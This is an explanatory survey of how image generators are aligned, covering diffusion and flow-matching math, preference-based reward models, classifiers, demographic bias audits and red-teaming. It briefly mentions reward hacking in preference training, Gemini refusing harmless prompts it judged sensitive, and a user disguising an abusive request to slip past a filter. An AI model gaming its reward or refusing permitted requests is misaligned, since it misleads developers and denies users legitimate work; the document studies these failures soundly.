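# Aligning Image Generators: Preference Training, Filtering, Red-Teaming and the Standards Behind Them

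## How image generators work and what aligning one means

An image generator is a neural network that turns a written prompt into a picture. The systems that made the technology widely known in 2022, including OpenAI's DALL·E 2, Google's Imagen and Stable Diffusion, learned from enormous collections of captioned pictures, mostly from the internet. They were trained only to produce similar pictures, so whatever was common in the collection is common in the output, wanted or not. Aligning an image generator means changing the model, or the system around it, so that its pictures serve the people who ask for them and respect other people's interests and the law. Developers mostly do this with methods first used on language models: training on human preferences, filtering, and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system produce what it should not). How well these methods work for images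 depends on how the generator works.

### From prompt to picture

A user might give an image generator the prompt "a doctor in a hospital corridor". *i1* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes one current generator, a three-billion-parameter model built at Princeton whose weights, data and code are public.

A language model rewrites the user's prompt before it reaches this generator, because Zeng and colleagues found that training on long captions gives a stronger model that does badly on short prompts. For short prompts, they instruct the language model to write 75 to 150 words and to make up textures, materials and lighting. The language model therefore fills in much of what the user left open, quite possibly including what the doctor looks like.

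A text encoder then converts the longer prompt into a list of vectors, which the generator uses throughout generation. The generator builds the picture in a compressed space. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) introduced this design for diffusion models in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, arguing that most of the bits in a digital image describe imperceptible details. They train an encoder that shrinks a picture's height and width by a fixed factor and a decoder that restores them. With a factor of 8, a picture of 1024 by 1024 pixels becomes a grid of 128 by 128 short vectors, and all the heavy computation happens on that grid.

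For our doctor the grid starts as pure random noise. What the network does with it depends on how it learned. During training, a program takes a compressed training picture $x_0$, draws random noise $\varepsilon$ from a normal distribution, and mixes the two:

$$x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t \varepsilon$$

As the step number $t$ rises, $\alpha_t$ shrinks and $\sigma_t$ grows, until almost nothing of the picture is left. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, the paper that made the approach competitive, used 1,000 steps. The network $\varepsilon_\theta$ receives the noisy mixture, the step number and the encoded caption $c$, and has to predict the noise. Its loss is the squared error:

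$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x_0, c, t, \varepsilon}\,\big\|\varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\big\|^2$$

This formula has no term for beauty, accuracy or harm. A picture influences the model only because it was in the training set.

The network cannot recover the exact noise, since many different pictures could have led to the same mixture. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, the best prediction under squared error is the average noise over all of those possibilities. That average turns out to carry the information a generator needs, because it is proportional to the score, the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable:

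$$\varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) \approx -\sigma_t \nabla_{x_t} \log p_t(x_t \mid c)$$

Subtracting predicted noise therefore moves the grid towards pictures that are probable given the prompt, and "probable" here means frequent in the training data. If most of the captioned doctors were men in white coats, that is where the score points. (Networks could predict the score directly, but Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, show that it can grow without bound as the noise vanishes, while the noise prediction stays bounded and is easier to learn.)

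To draw the doctor, the sampler uses the network to estimate the noise, removes a little of it, and repeats. Ho and colleagues' version also adds a small amount of fresh noise at every step but the last. Zeng and colleagues use 250 steps in their low-resolution experiments. Large shapes form before details, and at the end the decoder turns the grid into pixels.

One ingredient is missing. To tie the picture more tightly to the prompt, samplers use guidance, which pushes each denoising step further in the prompt's direction. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, delete the caption from a random share of training examples, so that one network learns to predict noise both with a prompt and without. The sampler then computes both predictions and exaggerates the difference:

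$$\tilde{\varepsilon} = (1 + w)\,\varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) - w\,\varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t)$$

At $w = 0$ this is the ordinary prediction. As $w$ grows, individual pictures get better, but the set of pictures gets less varied. Raising $w$ too far can also lower some quality scores. When Zeng and colleagues raised the guidance scale of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium from its default of 7 to 16, its score for rendering long text rose from 0.322 to 0.368, but its score on a benchmark that also judges aesthetics fell from 61.9 to 50.1.

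An older form of guidance followed the gradient of a separate image classifier. Ho and Salimans objected to it partly because such steps can be read as an adversarial attack on the classifier, raising its score without necessarily improving the picture. The same concern applies whenever a learned scoring model steers a generator.

Most leading systems, including i1, now train with flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. In its most common form, the mixture lies on a straight line between picture and noise, $x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\varepsilon$, and the network learns to predict the velocity along that line, $\varepsilon - x_0$, again by minimizing squared error. Generation starts from noise and follows the predicted velocity back to a picture in small steps. Lai and colleagues show that, given the noise level, simple algebra converts a prediction of the noise, score, clean picture or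 velocity into any of the other three. An alignment method derived for noise prediction can therefore usually be rewritten for a flow model.

### Generators inside a language model

Some image generators are autoregressive, meaning they produce a picture piece by piece, with each piece conditional on everything before it, the way a language model writes text. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes GPT-4o's image generation this way and contrasts it with DALL·E, a diffusion model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), one neural network handles text, audio and images as both inputs and outputs.

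Native image generation changes alignment considerably. The newsletter Interconnects points out that with DALL·E, GPT-4o rewrote the user's prompt and passed it to a separate model, while a native generator lets the company shape images together with the rest of the model's behaviour. A sample image in OpenAI's launch post shows a whiteboard that lists a "unified post-training stack" among the advantages. The probability of an output also becomes easy to compute, at least for the sequence the network itself produces, because it is the product of the probabilities of the pieces. The model that receives the request can also decline it in words. But a generator that accepts uploaded photographs and follows detailed instructions can do new damage, and OpenAI lists altering pictures of real people among the risks that DALL·E did not pose in the same way.

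### What language models lend

Classic preference training has three stages. Developers first fine-tune a language model on example answers. They then show people pairs of answers to the same prompt and use their choices to train a reward model, a network that scores answers, to give the preferred one a higher score. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Image researchers first copied this procedure, but according to *Seeing Through Preferences* (2026), it needed a lot of computation and led to reward hacking, in which scores rose but what they were meant to measure did not improve. Many have since moved to methods that learn directly from the preference pairs.

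Before training a language model, developers filter out documents they do not want it to learn from. After release, safety classifiers screen what users type and what the model answers. In red-teaming, people or other models write prompts meant to make the model break the rules, and developers use the prompts that succeed to measure and repair its weaknesses.

Under preference training lies one objective, which text and image models share. Write $\pi_\theta(x \mid c)$ for the probability that the model in training gives output $x$ for prompt $c$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the same quantity in the reference model (a frozen copy from before alignment training), and $r(c, x)$ for the reward. Training seeks

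$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{c}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c)}\,[r(c,x)] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid c)\big)\Big]$$

The second term is the KL penalty, a cost that grows as the model's outputs drift from those of the reference model, and $\beta$ sets its weight. This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(x \mid c) = \frac{1}{Z(c)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)\,\exp\!\big(r(c,x)/\beta\big)$$

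where $Z(c)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. In words, the ideal aligned model is the old model with every output reweighted by the exponential of its reward. Say the reference model answers our prompt with a sharp, well-composed picture one time in five, and the reward model gives those pictures one point more than the rest. At $\beta = 5$ their share creeps up to 23%. At $\beta = 0.5$ it is 65%, and at $\beta = 0.1$ practically every picture is of the favoured kind. Lai and colleagues describe the same trade: a small $\beta$ buys reward at the cost of diversity and invites reward hacking, while a large one keeps the model safe from both and changes little.

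Preference training reweights the reference model's probabilities, so it cannot produce a picture to which that model gave zero probability, and it is no substitute for learning from the right pictures. It also cannot rule out a picture that the reference model could produce, because reducing a probability to exactly zero would take an infinitely negative reward. With $\beta = 1$, scoring ten points below the alternatives divides a picture's relative odds by about 22,000, but a service that draws millions of pictures a day may still produce such pictures. A filter that discards every flagged picture in effect applies the infinite penalty, but only to the pictures it flags.

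### Where pictures differ from text

A language model can refuse because a refusal is text. The reference model already gives "I can't help with that" some probability, and preference training can raise it. An image model on its own produces a picture for every prompt, so the closest it can come to refusing is to produce a different picture from the one requested, and training must specify which. Products get around this by having a language model handle the request first. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 reports results on prompts that OpenAI designed to elicit forbidden images. Before any blocking, 22.0% of the pictures from the ordinary mode broke the company's policy, compared with 6.7% from the "thinking" mode, where a reasoning model works on the request first. OpenAI attributes the drop to training the reasoning model to turn adversarial requests into safe ones.

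Another difficulty is that both the KL penalty and the direct preference methods need $\pi_\theta(x \mid c)$, the probability of a finished output, which is hard to compute for a diffusion model. A language model gets it by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens, which it has already computed. A diffusion model can reach the same picture along countless denoising paths, and the exact probability is a sum over all of them. Ho and colleagues could only report a bound, and they found that even the bound was a poor guide to image quality. On a standard set of small pictures, the version of their loss that gave the slightly better bound produced clearly worse images, scoring 13.51 on the usual measure of distance from real pictures, while the other version scored 3.17.

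The usual solution is to compare denoising paths instead of final pictures. Each denoising step is a simple normal distribution, so comparing the trained model with the reference model at one step reduces to comparing their noise predictions, and the KL penalty becomes a sum of squared differences between those predictions. The divergence between two sets of paths is never smaller than the divergence between the final pictures, so this penalty also penalizes changes in the paths that don't affect the final pictures. Calculating the full sum also takes a lot of computation. Lai and colleagues put the number of steps at a hundred to a thousand, for both models and for both pictures in every preference pair. Practical methods therefore sample one step at a time, which adds a further approximation.

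People judge only whole, finished pictures. Reward models for text usually score whole answers too, but a reader can at least point to the sentence where an answer goes wrong. In a diffusion model, every step changes every part of the grid. We can estimate the finished picture from any intermediate step, as $\hat{x}_0 = (x_t - \sigma_t\,\varepsilon_\theta)/\alpha_t$, but early in the process that estimate is a blur because it averages over many possible pictures, and a reward model trained on finished pictures provides little useful information about a blur. Preference training for images therefore repeatedly runs into the problem of working out which of 250 steps earned the reward.

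Breaking quality into parts that a program can check does not solve the problem either. The model i1 comes close to much larger models on automated tests of whether the requested objects and words appear in the image, but Zeng and colleagues concede that its pictures remain "noticeably inferior in overall visual quality".

### Where one can intervene

The route from training set to screen leaves four places at which a developer can act.

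| Place | What the developer changes | Does it stay with a downloaded model? |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Which pictures and captions the model learns from | Yes, unless someone trains the missing material back in |
| Weights | The trained model's parameters, through preference training or concept removal (making it unable to draw a chosen thing) | Yes, until someone trains it further |
| Sampling | Prompt rewriting, guidance, and the denoising steps themselves | No, the user runs the sampling code |
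| Checks around the model | Classifiers on prompts, uploaded images and finished pictures | No |

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can use all four. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), for instance, describes safety classifiers on the training data, policy checks before a request reaches the generator, and a monitor that examines the inputs and then the finished picture. The last column of the table matters a great deal for an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and change. Anyone who downloads i1 can run it without any of these checks, so any restraint has to come from its training data and weights. Zeng and colleagues left data filtering and reinforcement learning for future work.

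## What counts as an undesired image

An image generator can fail by producing a hand with seven fingers, a fake nude of a schoolteacher, or a thousand portraits of doctors, all of them men. Someone who saw only the pictures would spot the first failure, could not be sure about the second, and would find nothing wrong with any single portrait in the third. Each failure calls for a different test, so developers need to know which one they are targeting before they choose where to intervene.

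### Kinds of failure and how to test for them

Some undesired images are just poor quality. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card* (2026) lists blurry small text, occasional confusion between left and right, and drawn editing marks left in the finished picture. These flaws usually affect only the user, who can try again, so developers measure average quality. For Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2.6 / MAI-Image-2.6-Flash Model Card* (2026), raters chose between pictures from different models based on fit to the prompt and visual appeal. Their choices determined each model's score on the Elo scale, which is also used in chess. Microsoft tests safety separately, with adversarial prompts. Separate tests are necessary because a model can win nine comparisons in ten and still produce a seriously harmful image once in ten thousand requests.

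Sexual images of children are harmful regardless of who asks for them or why. OpenAI compares uploaded pictures with a database of known abuse material, which requires no judgement, and then runs a classifier to find new material. Applying even an absolute rule can require estimating whether the person shown is a child. When GPT-4o's image generation launched, OpenAI's classifier for photorealistic children caught 97% of those in its test set, but one in five of the pictures it flagged showed something else. OpenAI had tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children.

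With adults, the harm often depends on who is in the picture. A sexual picture of an invented woman can look just like a non-consensual intimate image, which is a nude or sexual picture of an identifiable person made or shared without that person's consent. To tell them apart, a tester has to know who the woman is and whether she agreed. Identity matters in innocent pictures too. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* describes a test of whether the system refuses or defuses prompts for public figures, and how often one appears anyway. For GPT-4o, OpenAI dropped its blanket ban on images of public figures and let users generate pictures of adult public figures who had not opted out, within its other rules. This change made an ordinary portrait of a president acceptable, though it would have counted as a failure before.

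Whether gore, hate symbols or nudity count as undesired depends on what the picture is for and what the user asked for. OpenAI's rules for GPT-4o allow hateful symbols in critical, educational or neutral settings, and violence in fiction, but restrict photorealistic gore. OpenAI also tested DALL·E 3 on innocent prompts that had led early versions to produce racy pictures, which these users hadn't requested, though someone else might have wanted them. A test set for this kind of failure needs to include the prompt with each picture.

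An image can also be undesired because it is a copy, even if its content is pleasant and harmless. OpenAI found that models like DALL·E 2 sometimes reproduced training images, traced the problem to images that occurred many times in the dataset, and removed near-duplicates. Testing for copying requires comparing outputs with the training set, which usually only the developer has. That comparison won't catch a trademarked cartoon character in a new pose, since no training image matches it. For that, the tester needs a list of protected characters and has to know whether the user holds a licence. OpenAI also made GPT-4o refuse requests for the style of a living artist. The rule has to apply to the request, because the image doesn't show whether the artist is alive.

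Finally, some undesired patterns appear only across many images. One picture of a male doctor doesn't show that a generator depicts too many doctors as men. A tester has to generate many images from the same prompt and compare the mix with a target, and people disagree about what the target should be.

### One picture, several verdicts

Whether a picture is a non-consensual intimate image can depend on whether it shows a real person and whether she agreed to its being made and shared. For example, a generator could give three users the same realistic picture of a woman, bare from the waist up, with a surgeon's ink marks on her chest. The first user is a surgeon who wants it for a leaflet, and the woman does not exist. The second is a patient who has uploaded her own photograph to see where the scars would run. The third is a man who has uploaded a colleague's holiday photograph and mentioned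 surgery to get past a filter. Only the man's picture is a non-consensual intimate image, though the patient's would become one if somebody at the clinic posted it online without her consent.

A classifier that receives only the finished picture can detect the nudity, the ink marks and the photographic style, and can estimate that the woman is an adult. With a gallery of known faces, it could also recognise a celebrity. It can't determine whether an unfamiliar face belongs to a real person, whether that person agreed, or where the picture will end up.

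More training doesn't help, because a classifier gives identical inputs the same verdict. If 50 out of 1,000 such pictures are abusive, it either passes all 1,000 or blocks them all and turns away 950 legitimate users. (In general, if a share $p$ of the requests behind a given picture is abusive, an image-only classifier's error rate on that picture is at least the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$.) A company can avoid this choice by banning realistic nudity altogether, but the rule then tests for nudity instead of consent, and it blocks the surgeon too.

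Checking more than the output helps. For ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI analyses the prompt and uploaded pictures together to look for malicious edits. This could distinguish the surgeon, who uploaded nothing, from the other two. It could not reliably distinguish the patient from the colleague's harasser unless users proved who they were, and no check during generation can detect what someone does with the picture afterwards.

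### Where the benchmarks disagree

Researchers who build safety datasets have to turn these distinctions into labels. In *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) took eleven categories from OpenAI's content policy for DALL·E and labelled each of about 10,000 real and generated pictures as safe or unsafe. In *T2ISafety*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) drew on regulations and several companies' rules to define 44 categories in three domains: toxicity, privacy and fairness. The table compares both with the policy areas in OpenAI's September 2026 evaluation.

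| Kind of picture | UnsafeBench | T2ISafety | OpenAI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual, hateful or violent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Political | Own category | Only as pictures of politicians | Own category |
| Deception and spam | Own categories | No | No separate category |
| Real people | No separate category | Any public figure | Fabricated or compromising depictions, under "other" |
| Identity documents | No | Yes | No separate category |
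| Protected characters and works | No | Yes | No separate category |
| Demographic skew | No | Yes | No |

The treatment of public figures matters most in practice. When Li and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 3 Medium prompts for public figures, only 18.7% of the pictures counted as safe, against 62.1% for the older SDXL. SDXL may be more restrained or just worse at likenesses, and the score can't distinguish the two. Many of the pictures counted as unsafe would be correct responses under OpenAI's rules for GPT-4o.

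Classifiers learn their trainers' definitions of an undesired image. Li and colleagues compared several classifiers using F1, a score that combines recall with precision (the share of flagged pictures that break the rule) and reaches 1 when both are perfect. A classifier called MultiHeaded scored 0.94 on its own makers' data and 0.50 on UnsafeBench. PerspectiveVision, which Qu and colleagues trained, scored 0.81 on UnsafeBench and 0.50 on the MultiHeaded team's data. Unfamiliar picture styles probably account for part of the drop, but the teams also defined "unsafe" differently.

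Qu and colleagues found that the classifiers they compared detected sexual and shocking pictures best, with F1 scores near 0.8, and did worst on hate, harassment and self-harm, with scores below 0.6. That fits the surgical example, since nudity is visible while harassment depends on a target, but it explains only part of the gap. Many of these classifiers cover only a few categories, and GPT-4V, the best of them, missed neo-Nazi symbols in tattoos, even though anyone who knows the symbols could recognize them from the image alone.

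### Who appears when the prompt does not say

People disagree most about how image generators should depict people. Reasonable people differ on what a hundred pictures of "a doctor" should look like, while hardly anyone disputes that blurry text is undesired.

In early 2023 Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, in *Stable Bias*, audited Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2 and DALL·E 2. They asked for a "photo portrait" of someone in each of 146 occupations from US labour statistics. An invented person has no gender or ethnicity to look up, so they avoided labelling faces directly. They generated 2,040 further pictures from prompts that did name a gender and an ethnicity, sorted these into 24 clusters by visual similarity, and measured which clusters the occupational portraits resembled. One cluster, dominated by prompts for white men and for people of unspecified gender, took 40.1% of the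 portraits. They then ranked the occupations by the share of women who actually work in them and divided the ranking into fifths:

| Occupations | Women in the US workforce | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DALL·E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth with the fewest women | 7.5% | 8.5% | 5.3% | 1.4% |
| Middle fifth | 47.1% | 32.2% | 23.1% | 6.0% |
| Fifth with the most women | 86.8% | 83.0% | 78.3% | 56.3% |

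The last three columns give the share of portraits in clusters associated with the word "woman". Mixed occupations had the worst results. In the fifth of occupations with the most Black workers, 22.1% of the real workforce is Black, but 16.8% of Stable Diffusion 1.4's portraits and only 4.5% of DALL·E 2's fell into clusters associated with "Black".

Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues found in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022) that Stable Diffusion often turned an imbalance in an occupation into an extreme one. Newer models still do this. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) covers 75 professions. The share of men in the pictures followed labour statistics closely (a correlation of 0.87) but exceeded them in stereotypically male jobs, where OpenAI's GPT Image 1 drew men 96% of the time.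 *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) tested four generations of Stable Diffusion on 20 occupations. The share of women fell short of the US workforce by an average of 27 percentage points in version 1.5, 31 in SDXL and 20 in version 3 Medium. Women are 48% of American scientists but were between 1% and 18% of the generated ones.

Audits can contradict one another. Luccioni and colleagues found that captions of generated images of cleaners mentioned women more often than the labour data would predict, while in *Newer Is Not Fairer* the models drew far too few female cleaners. *BiasIG* (2026) compared eight open models and found that most were fairly balanced by sex but much less so by race.

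The choice of prompts probably explains a good deal of this. Li and colleagues avoided occupations and asked for people with particular traits, activities or illnesses. Their measure of skew is

$$1 - \frac{H(P)}{\log n}, \qquad H(P) = -\sum_{x} P(x)\log P(x)$$

where $P(x)$ is the share of pictures that show group $x$ and $n$ is the number of groups. It gives 0 for equal shares and 1 if everyone belongs to the same group. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium scored 0.008 for gender, which corresponds to a split of about 55 to 45. This is the same model that fell 20 points short of the workforce when the prompts named jobs. A generator can draw nearly as many women as men overall and still sort them into different occupations.

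OpenAI's own figures for GPT-4o have the same feature. In pictures of individuals, 79% were men, down from 86% for DALL·E 3, and 67% were white, down from 90%. But when OpenAI generated 20 pictures for each prompt, only 46% of the prompts produced more than one gender.

*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) found a stronger skew with even less specific prompts. It gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 four prompts, including "a person" and "someone", 400 times each. Both models drew white people more than 96% of the time. Gemini favoured women and GPT Image favoured men. The difference from OpenAI's 67% could come from the prompts, the newer version, or the use of a programming interface, where ChatGPT's language model may not add detail to the request.

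Skewed defaults would matter less if users could easily override them. In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this with sets of three prompts for one scene, such as a person, a Black person and a white person sprinting on a track. When the prompt left the attribute open, Alibaba's Qwen-Image drew the stereotype in 52% of pictures and its opposite in 5%. A second automated judge gave 37% and 3.5%. These are not general rates, because Dai and colleagues selected scenes where Qwen-Image leaned towards the stereotype, about two fifths of their candidates. Requests for the stereotype succeeded 72% of the time and requests for its opposite 48%. In scenes where every neutral picture had shown the stereotype, these success rates were 97% and 54%. Qwen-Image drew a man every time the prompt asked for "a woman mover".

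Better prompt following does not remove stereotyped defaults. GPT Image 2's images matched the neutral prompts 99.6% of the time, but it had the highest stereotype score of the four models Dai and colleagues compared.

### Two corrections that went wrong

In July 2022, OpenAI tried to correct DALL·E 2 with a new technique for prompts that described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". OpenAI said the technique would make the pictures "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population". It was applied at the system level, which suggests that the model itself was unchanged. Luccioni and colleagues report that many outsiders suspected the system was adding words to people's prompts.

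In this kind of prompt rewriting, a program detects that a prompt mentions a person of unspecified gender or ethnicity and inserts a term such as "woman" or "Black", chosen at rates the developer has set, before passing the prompt to the generator. The method needs no retraining, and the developer can change the rates quickly. However, it works only to the extent that the generator follows the inserted term. In the scenes where Qwen-Image's default was strongest, a rewriter that specified each of two options half the time would produce the less stereotypical one in only about 27% of pictures.

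OpenAI reported that users were 12 times more likely to say that DALL·E's pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. This figure is hard to interpret without the starting rate, since a rise from 1% to 12% and a rise from 8% to 96% would both fit it. It also doesn't measure whether the pictures still matched the prompt. According to NBC News' *No quick fix*, the BuzzFeed data scientist Max Woolf pointed out on the day of the announcement that they matched less well than before, and other users agreed. A later audit by Luccioni and colleagues still found DALL·E 2 the most skewed of the three systems they tested, although they could not check what OpenAI was doing to their prompts.

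Google overcorrected when it let its Gemini chatbot generate pictures of people in February 2024. Within three weeks, users were outraged over Black Nazi soldiers, Black Vikings and apparent refusals to draw white people (Gizmodo, 2024). Critics including Elon Musk called the company "woke" (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*). Google suspended the feature. Raghavan, the senior vice president responsible, conceded that some of the pictures were "inaccurate or even offensive", but denied that Google had wanted Gemini to refuse any group (Raghavan, 2024, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*).

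Google gave two causes in a statement quoted by The Decoder (2024). It had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to allow for prompts where a range is clearly wrong. Separately, the model had become much more cautious than intended and refused harmless prompts that it treated as sensitive. These faults need different repairs, because reducing over-refusal would not have corrected the images of Vikings.

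A picture of a Black Viking is not an undesired image in itself, and someone who asks for one should get it. The mistake was to treat "a Viking" as if it left race open. The prompt "a German soldier in 1943" mostly settles the soldier's race without mentioning it, while "a chief executive" does not. Telling such prompts apart takes knowledge of history, so a word list can't do it. Dai and colleagues ran into a related difficulty when they tried to reduce Qwen-Image's defaults by rewriting prompts and adjusting their encoded form. A combined score for bias and fit to the prompt rose by up to 9.5 points when they supplied the stereotype that a prompt evoked, but by at most 2.9 when the system had to look it up.

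OpenAI later built a test for the kind of error seen in Gemini. It uses prompts such as "the founding fathers", for which the people shown should not vary, and measures how often the images match expectations. DALL·E 3 scored 92% and GPT-4o 97%. If the user specifies other attributes, OpenAI wants the model to comply even when the result is historically false.

### Which mix to aim for

Almost everyone agrees that a generator should follow a prompt that specifies who is in the picture. The quarrel is over prompts that don't.

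One answer is that the people in generated images should match real-world demographics. Outsiders can check this target against statistics, and a company that adopts it can answer the charge that it is imposing its politics. A generator that makes almost all scientists men also misinforms people about science. But someone has to choose which population and which statistics to match. OpenAI named the world's population in 2022, whereas auditors mostly use US labour data, and the comparison in *Newer Is Not Fairer* puts women at 46% or 29% of cleaners depending on which official category one picks. A perfect match would also mean showing women in only 7.5% of portraits from the most male-dominated fifth of occupations, and critics can fairly object that such pictures help keep those occupations male-dominated.

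Another answer is that the images should match the training data. The argument for this is that the developer doesn't have to make a judgment about society, and any gap between the data and the output is clearly the model's error. Such gaps are common. *Fair Diffusion* (2023) compared Stable Diffusion's images with the LAION-5B dataset and found that coaches were about equally skewed in both, designers were less skewed in the images, and teachers were nearly balanced in the data but skewed in the images.

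Guidance is one possible reason. The formula in the previous section pushes samples towards a distribution proportional to $p(x \mid c)^{1+w}/p(x)^{w}$, though real samplers only approximate it. Say men appear in 70% of the training pictures of doctors and in half of all training pictures of people. In that distribution, each unit of $w$ multiplies the odds of a male doctor by 7/3, so the share of men rises to about 84% at $w=1$ and 93% at $w=2$. The modesty is also a little misleading, since developers choose the data. OpenAI found that filtering DALL·E 2's training set could itself lead to fewer pictures of women.

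Li and colleagues' measure uses equal shares for each group as its target. The best defence of this target starts from Luccioni and colleagues' point that invented people have no inherent gender or ethnicity. If a picture of a made-up doctor doesn't represent the staff of any real hospital, it can't be inaccurate about them, and it's hard to say why one group should appear more than another. But each group's fair share depends on how the groups are defined. Li and colleagues merged seven racial groups from an earlier dataset into five, which raised the fair share of each from 14% to 20%. Applying equal shares without an exception for historical subjects also leads to images like Gemini's racially diverse Vikings.

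The remaining position is that developers should concentrate on following prompts and worry less about defaults, because users know what they want, and a teacher in Lagos wants different images from an advertiser in Oslo. Qwen-Image weakens this argument, since it did not follow requests equally well in both directions. The approach also leaves people whom the default omits to write longer prompts. OpenAI took a similar position for GPT-4o. It denied that there is a single correct balance, pointed users to explicit prompts and personalisation, and hoped eventually to fit defaults to each user's location. Its system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 contains no demographic test, so outsiders can't tell from it how close OpenAI is to doing this.

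## Learning a reward from human judgements of images

Nobody can write down the reward $r(c,x)$ in the preference-training objective, so developers estimate it from people's choices. For images, they collect prompts, generate several pictures for each, ask people which they prefer, and train a reward model to predict their answers.

### From votes to a number

In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) built the first general-purpose reward model of this kind for images. They selected 10,000 prompts on varied topics from DiffusionDB, a public collection of 1.8 million prompts from real users. Each selected prompt had four to nine generated pictures. Annotators from a data-labelling company rated every picture from 1 to 7, flagged problems such as distorted bodies or violence, and then ranked the pictures for each prompt. This took two months and produced 136,892 pairs. Ranking nine pictures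 yields up to 36 pairs and takes much less work than judging each pair separately. Comparisons also don't require annotators to use the rating scale in the same way, which matters because one annotator's 5 may be another's 6.

The usual way to turn pairs into numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assumes that the probability of people choosing one picture over another depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

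$$P(x_1 \succ x_2 \mid c) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(c,x_1) - r(c,x_2))}}$$

Suppose the network gives two pictures of a lighthouse rewards of 1.2 and 0.4. From the gap of 0.8, the network predicts that people will choose the first picture 69% of the time. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the actual choice. If the annotator chose the first picture, the loss is 0.37 and training widens the gap a little. If the annotator chose the second, the loss is 1.17 and training narrows the gap, with a gradient more than twice as large. If ten annotators split seven to three in favor of the first picture, the loss is lowest at a gap of $\ln(7/3)$, or about 0.85.

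The gap between two images' rewards reflects how lopsided the votes are, which can differ from how much better people think one image is. A tiny flaw that everybody notices produces a large gap. Adding 100 to both rewards doesn't change any prediction, so a reward of 10 means nothing on its own.

Most early reward models started from CLIP, a network trained on captioned pictures to turn an image and a text into two vectors that line up when the two match. The reward is the dot product of the two vectors, and training on votes shifts them so that preferred pictures line up better with the text. This training takes little compute. In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) trained their model, PickScore, in under an hour on eight graphics processors.

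### The datasets of 2023

Kirstain and colleagues thought the best judge of a picture is the person who wrote the prompt. They built a web app where people typed their own prompts, saw two pictures, and clicked on the better one or declared a tie. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, returned to paid annotators, but first had ChatGPT clean the prompts to remove style words, which often contradicted one another and favoured certain styles. In DiffusionDB, for example, 15% of the prompts named the fantasy illustrator Greg Rutkowski, and 28.5% mentioned the art site ArtStation.

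| Dataset | Who judged | What they were asked | Comparisons | Accuracy of the reward model | Accuracy of a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | Trained annotators | Rank by fit to the prompt, realism and harmlessness | 136,892 | 65.1% | 65.3% |
| Pick-a-Pic | App users, on their own prompts | Click the one you prefer | 583,747 | 70.5% (PickScore) | 68.0% |
| HPD v2 | 57 contractors | Rank by visual appeal and fit to the prompt | 798,090 | 83.3% (HPS v2) | 78.1% |

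Accuracy here is the share of unseen choices that the reward model, or another person, predicts correctly. The rows are not comparable. Pick-a-Pic gives half a point for some ties, which raises the accuracy of random guessing to 56.8%. HPD v2 compares images from generators of very unequal quality, and these easier pairs raise accuracy. Its annotators agreed 93% of the time when comparing Stable Diffusion 2 with the much weaker GLIDE, but only 65% when comparing it with Stable Diffusion 1.4.

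Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore's result superhuman, which is true in a narrow sense. Their human experts were friends and colleagues who did not know what the user had in mind, while PickScore was trained on the choices of more than 4,000 users.

### What replaced them

Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, collected 1.17 million comparisons that include images from newer generators and good real photographs, with 9 to 19 annotators for most pairs. They also replaced CLIP with a vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text as input, with seven billion parameters. Their network outputs a mean and a spread for each reward to represent uncertainty. With a spread of 1 on each lighthouse, the same gap of 0.8 would give a prediction of about 65% instead of 69%. Adding the spread raised accuracy on their own test only from 76.3% to 76.9%. CLIP, trained on the same data,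 reached 63.5%, so most of the gain came from the bigger network.

Ma and colleagues also ran the older models on all four test sets:

| Model | ImageReward test | Pick-a-Pic test | HPD v2 test | HPDv3 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, without votes | 57.1% | 60.8% | 65.1% | 48.6% |
| ImageReward | 65.1% | 61.1% | 74.0% | 58.6% |
| PickScore | 61.6% | 70.5% | 79.8% | 65.6% |
| HPS v2 | 65.7% | 63.8% | 83.3% | 65.3% |
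| HPSv3 | 66.8% | 72.8% | 85.4% | 76.9% |

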